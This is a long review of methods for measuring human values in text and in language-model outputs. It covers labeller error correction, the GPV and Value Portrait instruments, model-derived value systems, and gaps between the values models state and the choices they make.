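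Milkova and Rudnev then trained a smaller model on GPT-4's labels. It made the same errors more often, labelling 16% of conservation posts and 12% of self-transcendence posts as openness to change. When they applied it to over a million posts, stimulation ranked near the top and security near the bottom, the reverse of what surveys in Russia find. They suggest that people may not write most often about what matters most to them. That is plausible, but the model's bias also raises stimulation and lowers security, so it could explain part of the gap.

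Models underused the universalism label in the forced-choice test, but GPT-4 overused it in the other study, where it could mark any number of values on a post. It applied the label to every post that most experts did, but most experts agreed with only 19% of its universalism labels, so it used the label about five times as often as they did. The experts agreed very little with each other on universalism (a kappa of 0.163), so their labels are a weak standard. Still, the contrast suggests that a labeller's bias depends on the task as well as on the value. A model may choose benevolence over universalism when it has to pick one value, and add both when it can pick several.

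### Correcting a profile with a known error table

If researchers know how often a labeller makes each mistake, they can work backwards from the observed profile to the true one. *Using this correction requires a sample of texts with both human and automatic labels.* For a single value, let TPR be the share of texts expressing the value that the labeller marks correctly, and FPR the share of other texts that it marks by mistake. Then

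true share = (observed share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example of 200 texts, the labeller correctly labels 70.5% of universalism texts and mislabels 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. The observed share of universalism is 73.4/200, or 0.367. The corrected share is (0.367 − 0.029)/(0.705 − 0.029) = 0.5, which is the true share.

For ten values, the error rates form a 10 × 10 matrix C, whose entries give the chance that a text expressing one value receives a particular label. If p is the true profile and q the observed one, then q = Cp, and the correction is p = C⁻¹q. *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (2018) uses the same method to estimate the sizes of social groups. The correction recovers only the totals and doesn't fix errors in the vectors of individual texts.

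*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes in language models, applies the single-value formula to models' open responses. Its uncertainty estimates account for both the variation among responses and the limited number of human labels used to estimate the error rates.

Correcting for labelling errors can change the results substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model that labelled 3,850 segments of British police logs, of which people reviewed 250. After correction, the share of incidents involving mental ill health fell from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share involving homelessness fell from 9.7% to 2.9%. Rare categories are especially easy to overcount, because even a low false-positive rate can produce more false positives than there are true cases. If 2% of responses express hedonism, and a labeller correctly marks all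 of them but also wrongly marks 3% of the rest, the measured share will be 4.9%.

### When the correction fails

Each error table describes one labeller, and labellers differ widely. In the Russian test, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B had fairly low rates for most of the common confusions. Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of stimulation texts as hedonism, and SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of hedonism texts as stimulation. Models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than models from different families. Correcting one model's counts with the average table can therefore leave most of the error in place. If the Qwen model labelled the 200 texts and mistook benevolence for universalism at the average rate, it would count 22.9 universalism texts, and the average table would raise this only to about 25.

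The model's own table would give an answer that is right on average but unstable, because TPR − FPR would be only 0.171. Dividing by 0.171 turns an error of one percentage point in the observed share into an error of almost six points. When the difference is this small, a better labeller would help more than a correction.

A labeller's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this with models that judged whether exam answers were correct. On biology questions, one judge's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 and by 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5. When a correction used the same error rates for both models, one of the comparisons confidently favoured the wrong model.

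The same could happen with values. Suppose half of the responses from each of two chatbots express universalism and the other half benevolence. The labeller misreads 10% of the first chatbot's universalism responses as benevolence, and 50% of the second's, perhaps because the second often illustrates principles with stories about individuals. It never misreads benevolence as universalism. The observed shares of universalism are therefore 45% and 25%. Correcting both for the average error rate of 30% raises them to 64% and 36%, which widens the apparent difference from 20 points to 29 when the true difference is zero. To avoid this, researchers need human labels for each model they compare, which removes much of the saving from automatic labelling.

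The method also assumes that texts expressing a given value are similar in the test set and in the material being profiled. The Russian error table comes from clear, human-written texts, each with one main value, so it probably underestimates errors on a chatbot's long answers. The table also has no row for texts without any value, which are common in ordinary conversation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation, where a conveniently chosen test sample gives the wrong correction if errors are more common on some kinds of item.

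Some results can't be corrected. If a labeller never reports a value, there is no signal to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026) notes this problem with an automatic judge that found no faults in one set of conversations. If the observed share is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which avoids a negative share but does not recover the true one.

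Reducing the errors at their source is often more practical. In *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (2026), a follow-up to their study of Russian posts, Milkova and Rudnev repeatedly analysed the mistakes and revised their prompts, which brought the labels closer to the experts'. They also focused expert checks on recurring kinds of error. Both approaches, like the error table, move the profile towards the human labellers' readings.

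### Two labellers on the same story morals

A labeller's bias may matter less when researchers only need to compare two groups of texts. This can be checked with data from *Lessons Without Borders?*, in which GPT-4o and Gemini labelled the same 980 story morals. People wrote 588 of the morals, and GPT-4o and Gemini wrote 196 each. GPT-4o assigned values much less readily than Gemini, but the two agreed on 85.3% of their yes-or-no labels. Given how often each used "yes", that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.53.

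The table compares morals written by humans with morals written by GPT-4o. Each cell gives the percentage of human-written morals with the value, then the percentage of GPT-4o's, and the difference in percentage points.

| Value | GPT-4o as labeller | Gemini as labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 17.3 → 44.9 (+27.6) | 65.1 → 73.0 (+7.9) |
| Self-direction | 16.2 → 42.9 (+26.7) | 42.0 → 64.8 (+22.8) |
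| Benevolence | 12.9 → 33.2 (+20.3) | 29.3 → 41.3 (+12.0) |
| Universalism | 13.9 → 29.1 (+15.2) | 25.5 → 39.8 (+14.3) |
| Achievement | 3.6 → 2.0 (−1.6) | 14.3 → 17.3 (+3.0) |
| Tradition | 1.2 → 1.0 (−0.2) | 11.1 → 3.1 (−8.0) |

The absolute figures can't be interpreted without knowing which labeller produced them, since one assigns security to a sixth of the human morals and the other to two-thirds. The ranking of the differences between model and human morals varies less between labellers. With both labellers, the same four values exceed their human frequency by the most in GPT-4o's morals, and hedonism and power are less common than in human morals. Across all ten values, the differences found with the two labellers have a rank correlation of about 0.77 for GPT-4o's morals and 0.86 for Gemini's.

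However, the sizes of the differences depend on the labeller. The increase in security is more than three times as large with GPT-4o as with Gemini, partly because Gemini had already marked most of the human morals as security, which left less room for an increase. The small difference for achievement changes sign. Many of the disagreements concern borderline cases. For example, one moral was a warning that love and the desire for freedom can end in tragedy, which Gemini marked as security and GPT-4o did not. No person checked these labels, so a bias common to both labellers could have produced the shared order.

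### Using the circle to choose labels

Since opposite values should rarely appear together, Schwartz's circle might help a labeller to spot its own mistakes. *Beyond Independent Labels* tests this with a fine-tuned classifier for the 19 values of the later theory. Normally, the classifier assigns every value whose probability exceeds a threshold, without considering the others. The new step, called a decoder, instead chooses the set of labels with the highest total score:

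score = Σ uₖ + 0.1 × (closeness of neighbouring pairs) − 0.2 × (number of opposite pairs).

Here uₖ measures how far the probability of a chosen value lies above its threshold, on a log-odds scale. A value with a threshold of 0.30 and a probability of 0.33 has a uₖ of about 0.14. It would get a label on its own, but next to a strongly supported opposite value it would lose 0.2 and be dropped. The human label for one sentence about raising the retirement age for women was power. The classifier had added benevolence and universalism, and the decoder removed both.

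Such corrections were too rare to reduce errors overall. The decoder changed about 2.5% of the test sentences, and the average F1 score rose from 0.293 to 0.294, which could easily be due to chance. Among the wrongly added labels, the share opposite to every correct value fell from 50.9% to 50.7%, and the share close to a correct value rose from 19.1% to 19.5%. The first share may be so high because about half of the sentences have no correct value, so any label on them trivially counts as opposite to every correct value.

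The decoder made the label sets fit the circle slightly better, on a combined measure that the paper introduces. A random ordering of the values and an ordering based on how often they occur together in the training data had almost no such effect, so the improvement depends on Schwartz's order. Describing the circle in a prompt for Qwen2.5-72B also made its labels fit better, but its F1 score fell slightly and its average number of labels per sentence rose from 1.07 to 1.50.

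This approach cannot fix the main problem in the Russian test, because universalism and benevolence are neighbours on the circle. The decoder penalises opposites and rewards neighbours, so it cannot use the circle to detect when a labeller wrongly reports benevolence. Using the decoder, like asking about several values in one prompt, also means that finding the circle in the resulting profiles is no longer independent evidence that the labels are valid.

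## Psychometric tests of value profiles

Even if a labeller makes few mistakes on single texts, the profile built from its labels may be a poor measure of the author's values. Psychologists therefore also test whether a questionnaire's final scores are stable, fit the theory, match another instrument and predict something outside the test. Ye and colleagues ran all four tests on their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), with human bloggers. With language models, they tested stability, fit with the theory and prediction, and compared GPV's results with those of other instruments.

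### From free text to a profile

GPV rests on an old idea in psychology, that people's values influence what they notice. When a city plans a park, someone who values pleasure will tend to talk about recreation, and someone who values economic efficiency will talk about the cost. GPV collects such reactions from ordinary text and treats each one like a questionnaire item that the author has agreed with. It has four steps:

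1. A program cuts the text into segments of about 250 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo turns each segment into short statements of the author's views. From a blog post about returning to a religious training programme, for example, it would extract one statement about the joy of meeting old classmates and another about appreciating a teacher.
3. ValueLlama, the fine-tuned labeller, scores each statement from −1 to +1 on every value it considers relevant.
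4. The program averages the scores for each value.

Trained annotators approved most of the statements they checked from the second step, but they checked only 88, all from blogs. Bloggers mostly write about their own lives, whereas a chatbot often describes views without adopting them, such as when it lists arguments on both sides. The annotators' check therefore doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo can distinguish views the chatbot reports from those it recommends.

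### Stability

To measure stability, Ye and colleagues checked whether each statement's score had the same direction (support or opposition) as its author's average on the same value. The directions matched for 86.6% of the scores in 791 blogs and 86.8% of those in the responses of 17 language models.

These figures need a baseline, because statements about most values lean heavily one way. Suppose someone ignores who wrote each statement and always guesses the most common direction for the value in question. The counts that Ye and colleagues publish show how often this guess would be right:

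| | Blogs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Scored pairs of a statement and a value | 48,888 | 19,910 |
| Match the author's own average | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Match the most common direction for that value (calculated) | 84.5% | 86.5% |

Knowing the author improves the match by about two percentage points for bloggers and 0.3 points for models. Part of this small gain is automatic because each score is included in the average it is compared with. If an author has only one statement about power, its score will always match. If scores were coin tosses and every author had three statements on a value, 75% of the scores would match on average.

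On seven of the ten values, the averages of all 17 models pointed in the same direction. Every model's responses, on average, opposed conformity and supported achievement, which alone accounts for over a third of the pairs. The test therefore shows that GPV finds similar broad leanings in most models, but not that it can tell one model from another. A stricter test would build two profiles of each model from separate halves of its responses, then check whether the models that score high on a value in one half also score high on it in the other.

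### Agreement with a word count

Ye and colleagues compared GPV's scores for the bloggers with those from the personal values dictionary, an established tool that counts words associated with each value. The correlations between matching higher-order groups were only 0.04 for self-transcendence and for openness to change, 0.07 for conservation, and 0.09 for self-enhancement. Even at 0.09, one measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. With 791 bloggers, a correlation must reach about 0.07 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so only the self-enhancement correlation is clearly significant.

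The results for single values are mixed. The dictionary's and GPV's achievement scores correlate at 0.14, but their power scores correlate at 0.0004. The dictionary's power score correlates more strongly with GPV's achievement score (0.13) than with GPV's power score.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are weak, but count them as evidence of validity because most have the expected sign. They also argue that the dictionary misclassifies texts, giving the example of a diarist who picks up some money, which the dictionary counts towards power, and enjoys a teacher's praise, which it fails to count towards achievement. These criticisms are reasonable, but they undermine the comparison, because agreement with such a crude dictionary does little to validate GPV. If the dictionary is in fact a good measure, correlations this low count against GPV. A questionnaire completed by the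 bloggers would have been a better standard.

The researchers also report that male and female bloggers scored higher on the values that surveys associate with their gender, such as power for men and benevolence for women. This suggests the scores contain some information about the bloggers. But the comparison is a weak test of prediction, since men and women may blog about different topics.

### The expected structure

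Schwartz's theory predicts that scores on neighbouring values will rise and fall together, while scores on opposing values will move in opposite directions. To test this on models, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o write five open questions for each value. Many were dilemmas, such as whether to follow one's own vision for a team project or conform to the team's plan. The researchers then calculated how the value scores correlated across the 17 models.

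GPV's scores largely showed the predicted pattern, but scores from two other instruments, a set of questionnaires written for people and ValueBench, did not. ValueBench rewords questionnaire items as requests for advice and has another model rate how far each answer leans towards "yes". Both instruments produced almost only positive correlations, which Ye and colleagues attribute to some models' tendency to agree with everything. Centring the scores, which should remove such a tendency, did not produce the predicted pattern either.

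A second test used pairs of values from different theories that should be closely related:

| Pair of values | Questionnaires | ValueBench | GPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance and discomfort with ambiguity | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.65 |
| Individualism and self-direction | 0.21 | −0.38 | 0.61 |
| Indulgence and hedonism | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.65 |
| Concern for others and benevolence | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
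| Average | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.57 |

GPV has by far the highest average correlation, although ValueBench has the highest single correlation. Seventeen models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. For a single correlation of 0.57, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.82.

Ye and colleagues suggest that GPV does well partly because ValueLlama learned during training how values correlate, which makes its measurements more coherent. They present this as a strength, but it raises a larger problem. If the labeller has learned that self-direction and conformity conflict, its scores may show the conflict even if the models' behaviour does not.

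Suppose one model writes eight statements in favour of freedom and two in favour of rules, and another writes four and six. The labeller gives every statement about freedom +1 for self-direction and −1 for conformity, and does the reverse for every statement about rules. The first model then averages +0.6 on self-direction and −0.6 on conformity, and the second averages −0.2 and +0.2. The two values will correlate at exactly −1 however many models the researchers add, because each conformity score is the self-direction score with its sign reversed. The correlation comes from the labelling rule, so it can't be evidence that the models trade one value off against the other.

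Human questionnaires largely avoid this problem because people answer separate items for each value. Someone can say that both freedom and obedience matter to them, so it is informative when few people do. Pairs with similar meanings, such as indulgence and hedonism, raise the same problem, because a labeller that gives both names the same score on a sentence has shown only that it treats the words as similar in meaning.

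The labeller's knowledge probably doesn't fully determine the result. On the blogs, most values from the same higher-order group fell near each other, but conservation as a whole lay unexpectedly far from the other three groups. Researchers could measure the labeller's contribution by scoring self-direction on one half of each model's responses and conformity on the other. A negative correlation between these scores couldn't come from the labeller giving one statement opposite scores on the two values.

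### Predicting which model is safer

For language models, Ye and colleagues tested whether value profiles could predict which of two models is safer. They took safety scores for the 17 models from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, and built GPV profiles from the models' answers to 100 of its prompts. They used nine models to train a linear classifier, four to choose its best version, and four to test it, and repeated this with 30 random splits. Using GPV profiles, the classifier identified the safer model 85.6% of the time, with a spread of 14.1 points across the splits. Its accuracy was 67.8% with ValueBench profiles and 56.7% with questionnaire profiles.

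The 85.6% accuracy comes from Geert Hofstede's system for comparing national cultures, used alone. The researchers tried all 15 combinations of four value systems and reported the best result, which makes the figure optimistic. Schwartz's ten values alone reached 73%. Adding them to Hofstede's six dimensions lowered accuracy from 86% to 76%, which suggests that there were too many values for a classifier trained on only nine models. Four test models form only six pairs, so each pair accounts for almost 17 percentage points, and the 30 splits reuse the same 17 models.

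GPV also had an advantage over the questionnaires because it labelled answers to prompts from the safety benchmark itself. If a model explains how to commit a crime, a labeller can detect from the text that the answer is unsafe, whichever value it assigns. To show that the profiles predict safety, researchers would have to build them from harmless conversations and then test them on dangerous requests.

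### Choosing items by who agrees with them

Han and colleagues object to labelling values in text at all. They argue that a labeller records the values it perceives, which may differ from those of people who would say the same thing. Their evidence includes the test in which only two of 20 FULCRA labels matched the values of people who said they would answer as the chatbot did. In a parallel test of ValueNet, the dataset of human behaviour, one label in 20 matched.

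Han and colleagues met the same gap when they were building their own benchmark, Value Portrait. They first told GPT-4o to write responses that expressed a particular value, but only nine of 80 responses appealed especially to people who held the intended value. The response meant to express power advised a lonely user to cultivate influential circles to gain status, which they found forced. A more natural response suggested contacting family, old friends or colleagues. People who valued power and achievement were more likely to agree with it and people who valued benevolence were less likely to, which few labellers would have guessed from the text.

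Value Portrait therefore assigns values through the people who agree with a response:

1. The researchers selected 104 questions from chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum and a newspaper advice column, and GPT-4o wrote five different responses to each.
2. About 46 people per response rated how similar it was to their own thoughts, on a six-point scale.
3. The same people completed a 21-item questionnaire about their values.
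4. A response became an item for a value if its ratings correlated with people's scores on that value at 0.3 or more, and the correlation was statistically significant.

To profile a model, the researchers ask it to rate the same responses, average its ratings for each value, and centre the results.

This procedure removes the labeller's opinion, but some items probably passed by chance. The 520 responses and ten values give 5,200 correlations to test. If no response were related to any value, about 4% of correlations based on 46 people would still exceed 0.3 in one direction or the other, or roughly 220. Han and colleagues found 549. Perhaps a third or more of these could therefore be noise, including some of the surprising ones. The researchers cite the correlations as evidence of validity, but they also used them to choose the items. New raters would provide an independent check.

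Han and colleagues also note that when a response correlated with two values in the same direction, the two were usually close on Schwartz's circle. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who score high on benevolence also tend to score high on universalism, so ratings that happened to correlate with one would often correlate with the other. As with GPV, some of the structure comes from the instrument.

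For reliability, they report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items for one value hang together and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. For N items,

α = N/(N − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ²),

where σᵢ² is the variance of item i and σ² is the variance of the total score. If the items rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the items do separately, and alpha approaches 1. Across models, it ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power, above the usual threshold of 0.70. But alpha also rises with the number of items. Thirty items with equal variances and an average correlation of only 0.2 have an alpha of 0.88. A model's habit of choosing high or low ratings for everything would raise it further.

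The 44 models, tested in early 2025 and now superseded, mostly scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on tradition, power and achievement. The low achievement scores conflict with GPV, whose labeller marked 96% of the relevant statements by models as supporting achievement. This may be because GPV, like FULCRA, counts advice about doing a task well as achievement, whereas Value Portrait counts responses that ambitious people agree with.

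Value Portrait also assumes that its items measure the same values in language models as in people, which its tests on people can't support. Among people, agreement with the advice to contact old friends may be associated with ambition. A model may rate the same advice highly because it is sensible, and the benchmark will then raise its scores for achievement and power. Psychologists usually check that items work the same way in a new population before comparing scores, and language models are very different from people. When Han and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that the model understands benevolence poorly, but the items may instead measure something else in models.

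Which approach is better depends on the purpose. A response that urges a lonely person to seek influence promotes power to its reader, regardless of who would agree with it. Researchers studying what chatbots recommend need this perceived value, but it may be a poor guide to what the speaker values. Value Portrait targets the speaker's values more directly, but it has models rate ready-made responses rather than using the free text that GPV was designed for.

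### Profiles of people from their chats

With people, researchers can compare a profile inferred from free text with one from a validated questionnaire. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked 20 people, most of them students or recent graduates, to chat casually with a chatbot over several weeks. A language model then used each person's messages to predict their answers to a 57-item values questionnaire, which the participants had also completed themselves.

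Averaged over 19 values, 30.1% of the model's answers matched the person's exactly, and 63.6% were within one point on the six-point scale. Random guessing would achieve 16.7% and 44.4%. A model that always gave the same answer could beat these figures if people tend to choose similar ratings. For example, if 70% of their answers were 4, 5 or 6, always answering 5 would be within one point 70% of the time. The rank correlation between the two profiles, about 0.58, is better evidence that the chats contained some information about people's values.

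The model's answers were also at least as consistent as the participants' own, with a median reliability of 0.78, against 0.72 for the participants, across items belonging to the same value. The model's answers evidently reflected a coherent picture of each person, but that picture was often wrong. A high Cronbach's alpha for a language model's profile could likewise reflect consistent errors.

The model made some systematic errors. It overestimated self-direction, underestimated tradition, and treated values that participants hadn't mentioned as unimportant to them. One participant had rated his country's security 5, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. After reading this explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. Another had rated care for nature 6, and the model gave it 2. A chatbot's value profile can contain the same error if irrelevant texts are scored as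 zeros, since the chatbot may never have had a reason to mention nature.

Participants compared charts of the two profiles without knowing which was which, and 15 of the 20 (75%) said their own questionnaire represented them better. The other five preferred the model's version, and one of them realised she had misread some of the questions. The questionnaire is therefore an imperfect standard, and a person's approval of a profile is too, as the man who doubted his own answer shows. For this reason, Yun and colleagues treat such judgements as evidence of how people perceive the model, not of its accuracy.

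### Whether Schwartz's values suit models

All these tests take a list of values designed for people and apply it to text. A model has no body to keep safe and no family to be loyal to, so models may differ from one another along other dimensions. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, tried to derive a set of values from the models' own writing. They relied on the psycho-lexical hypothesis, which holds that people eventually develop words for the differences they care about.

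They gathered existing collections of model responses, and the Kaleido model produced most of the value labels. After removing near-duplicates, they had 123 specific values, such as equity, adventure and punctuality. They then asked 33 models one question about each value and scored the answers with GPV. Finally, they used principal component analysis, which finds groups of scores that rise and fall together. It produced five factors:

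| Factor | Strongest specific values | Cronbach's alpha | Closest basic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.957 | benevolence (0.645) |
| Risk-taking | challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.919 | security (−0.779) |
| Rule-following | realism, order, responsibility | 0.842 | security (0.624) |
| Self-competence | confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.761 | achievement (0.655) |
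| Rationality | objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | 0.722 | universalism (0.465) |

The last column gives each factor's strongest correlation with one of Schwartz's ten values. Four of the factors seem to have close counterparts in Schwartz's theory. For example, risk-taking correlates positively with self-direction and stimulation and negatively with security and conformity, much like Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. Only rationality has no close counterpart. It may be a real priority of models, or it may be a style of writing, since a neutral and well-evidenced answer can serve almost any goal.

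How the researchers created differences between models affects what the factors mean. Each of the 33 models answered under 21 prompts, which gave 693 "subjects". One prompt was neutral. The other 20 instructed the model to desire something, such as an exciting life or obedience to all laws, and 19 of them came from Schwartz's refined theory. About 95% of the subjects were therefore models playing a role. Some prompts were for excitement and others for safety, so a risk-taking factor is unsurprising. The factors may describe how models act out Schwartz's values, as labelled by GPV, better than they describe how models differ in normal use.

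The study compares the five factors with Schwartz's values on several tests. One of the two main tests is confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well a proposed grouping of values explains the correlations in the data. Its measures of fit include the comparative fit index (CFI), where higher is better, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), where lower is better. The other main test repeats the safety prediction from the GPV study.

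| Measure | Schwartz's four groups | Schwartz's ten values | Five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| RMSEA | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Safety prediction (%) | 81 ± 15 | 74 ± 16 | 87 ± 9 |

The five factors have the best CFI and the worst RMSEA. None of the three groupings meets the usual standards for fit, a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most about 0.08. The comparison is also biased towards the new system, which the researchers derived from half of the data and tested on the other half. Both halves probably contained the same models under different prompts. For Schwartz's system, they assigned the 123 specific values to his categories by using a language model to measure similarity of meaning, so a poor fit could mean that these assignments were bad.

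On safety, the five factors scored 87%, higher than both versions of Schwartz's values but almost the same as the 86% that Hofstede's dimensions, also designed for people, reached in the earlier study. The four Schwartz groups scored higher than the ten values they summarise, which again suggests that shorter lists work better for a classifier trained on so few models. In a third test, the researchers used each value system to train a chatbot. The five factors gave slightly better scores for harmlessness (−1.26 against −1.40) and helpfulness (2.16 against 2.13), but the researchers reported no margin of error.

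Ye and colleagues also checked whether profiles stayed the same across different kinds of question. For 17 models, they compared each model's five scores on ordinary value questions with its scores on prompts designed to provoke harm. The correlation averaged 0.87 but was only 0.19 for one early Mistral model. This is better evidence of stability than the match between statements and averages, because the two sets of scores come from separate responses. However, it lacks a baseline showing how strongly different models' scores correlate with each other. That correlation would also be high if nearly all models scored high on social responsibility and low on risk-taking.

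Another of their results suggests that GPV may mark values as relevant far too readily, which matters because every factor depends on its labels. The researchers scored 512 real conversations of kinds likely to involve values, including requests to write brief sentences for various job roles. On average, GPV marked 47.6 of the 123 specific values as relevant to each conversation. The researchers take this as proof that their list is comprehensive, but a reader would struggle to find 47 values in most exchanges with a chatbot.

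## Comparing labelled responses with stated values and choices

If a value profile describes values that a model holds, it should be similar across tasks. A model whose free responses support security should also rate security highly on a questionnaire and tend to choose the safer of two options. Researchers who test this usually find mismatches. Ye and colleagues, for example, got different results for the same 17 models from questionnaires and labelled free text.

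### Three explanations of a mismatch

A model may rate security as very important on a questionnaire, while a labeller finds little security in the advice the model writes. The labeller may have missed the support for security, or confused security with a neighbouring value such as conformity. Labels can also be wrong when researchers write the options themselves, because an option meant to express security may not do so.

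Another explanation is that the model's priorities really depend on context. It might favour security in medical advice and self-direction in career advice. Describing the model accurately would then require a separate profile for each context.

The model may also have no stable value of this kind. Its answers may depend on the wording of each prompt, in which case an average over many answers would mostly reflect how the prompts were worded.

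A model whose priorities depend on context can be hard to tell from one with no stable values, because a model with a separate habit for every prompt also depends on context in a trivial sense. A practical test is whether a few features of the situation predict the model's answers to new prompts that share those features, as they should if its priorities depend on context.

### Stated values, choices and advice

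Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values that seven models stated with the actions they chose. The researchers combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health, work and religion, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 items from Schwartz's survey, a language model wrote one action expressing the item and one rejecting it, which gave 7,392 pairs. The tested models rated how far they agreed with the item in that scenario and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions. For each task, the researchers averaged the answers to eight differently worded prompts.

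Their main measure is an F1 score that treats "disagree" as the answer to detect. This score ignores cases where a model agreed with an item and chose the action expressing it. Those cases are the large majority, so leaving them out makes the mismatch look bigger than it is. The kappa values in the table are approximate and derived from the published counts and F1 scores.

| Model | Mismatched pairs (%) | F1, average over countries | Kappa (calculated) |
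|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.3 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.7 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.5 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.1 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 16.3 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.2 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Stated values and choices are clearly but loosely related for six of the seven models, all except GPT-3.5-Turbo. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5-Turbo disagreed with an item and then chose the action that expressed it. It chose the action that expressed the item in about 97% of all pairs, so it may simply have picked whichever action sounded more positive. In most of Claude Sonnet 4's mismatches, it agreed with an item and then chose the action that rejected it.

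Some of these mismatches probably come from the labels on the actions. When 27 people from relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions, they judged 88% to be correct. If 12% of all the actions misrepresent their item, this could explain much of a mismatch rate of 14% to 19%. In one published example, about a religious group in the United States, a model agreed with loyalty but chose to criticise members publicly when it disagreed with them, rather than give them unwavering support in every instance. Many loyal people would do the same. In another example, a model rejected social power at work in India but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, as most managers do.

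Random variation is a less likely cause. When Shen and colleagues ran part of the test ten times at a low temperature (a setting that limits randomness), responses varied by less than 5%. They interpret the differences between countries as dependence on context. For GPT-4o-mini, F1 was 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in the Philippines. However, each item has only one pair of actions per scenario, so a difference between two countries on one item depends on 11 pairs in each, and the wording of those pairs could produce it. Several pairs per scenario would show whether the country or the wording caused the difference.

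Choosing between two ready-made actions is also unlike normal chatbot use. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* compares models' stated values with the free-text advice they give in response to 4,941 requests. GPT-4o wrote these requests in an everyday first-person style, based on 1,194 scenarios from existing datasets, and was instructed not to name any value. For each request, a model first states whether advice to this user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral towards each of the ten basic values. It then writes its advice twice, once directly and once after reasoning in four steps.

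ValueJudge, the study's two-stage labeller, then turns the advice into a value vector. Its kappa with human labels was about 0.62. The main text gives the sample size as 240 examples, but an appendix gives it as 160. Two people who independently labelled 240 texts reached a kappa of 0.81 on labels that combined presence and stance. Labeller error therefore adds noticeably to any mismatch.

The table shows how well the labels matched the stated values on 500 requests, as an F1 score averaged over the three stances. Random labels would score about 0.30.

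| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

The low overall scores partly result from the design. A model can rate six values as deserving encouragement, but a short piece of advice may only have room to develop three of them. The calculation treats values missing from the advice as neutral, so the other three count as mismatches even if the advice doesn't oppose any value. The study also reports a distance, which is the sum of the gaps between the stated and labelled scores divided by 20, the largest possible total. In this example the distance is 3/20, or 0.15. GPT-4o's average for direct advice was 0.17, so omissions alone could produce a gap of about that size. The prompts make omissions more likely because they tell ValueJudge to leave out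 a value unless it is at least 80% certain that the value is a primary driver of the advice.

Comparing direct advice with advice after reasoning is more informative, because an error that ValueJudge makes equally often in both will largely cancel out. Reasoning reduced the match between advice and stated values for three of the four models and slightly increased it for Gemini. The researchers call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring the advice closer to those values. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice, while security and universalism were more likely to carry over. GPT-4o may have failed to act on its reasoning, but good reasoning also involves considering some points and rejecting them. Reasoning might also lead to more balanced advice, and ValueJudge is instructed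 to score a non-committal list of options as 0.

Rewriting the advice gave further evidence against a simple failure. When GPT-4o's rewriter received feedback from other models on which stated values were missing or distorted, the match rose from 0.451 to 0.577. Revising only the reasoning produced a much smaller rise, from 0.432 to 0.444. The study used the same labeller to guide the changes and score the results, which favours the rewritten advice. But in blind comparisons, people who had a preference also chose the rewritten advice about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o could evidently express more of its stated values, but didn't when the request didn't call for it.

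### Priorities that change with the situation

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* deliberately varies the situation. The researchers selected 12 pairs of conflicting values, such as achievement and benevolence, and wrote three dilemmas for each pair. In one dilemma, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse. GPT-4o then wrote five versions of every dilemma under each condition. Ten models each answered 1,440 of these prompts and 40 questionnaire items, for a total of 14,800 responses.

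GPT-4o scored each response for similarity to the relevant values, from 1 to 6, and for stance towards them, from −2 to +2. Three people and GPT-4o also independently scored the same 150 responses. GPT-4o's similarity scores correlated with a person's at 0.75 on average, about as closely as the people's scores correlated with each other's (0.76). A correlation doesn't show whether GPT-4o consistently scores some values too high, but a constant error of this kind would again cancel out when conditions are compared.

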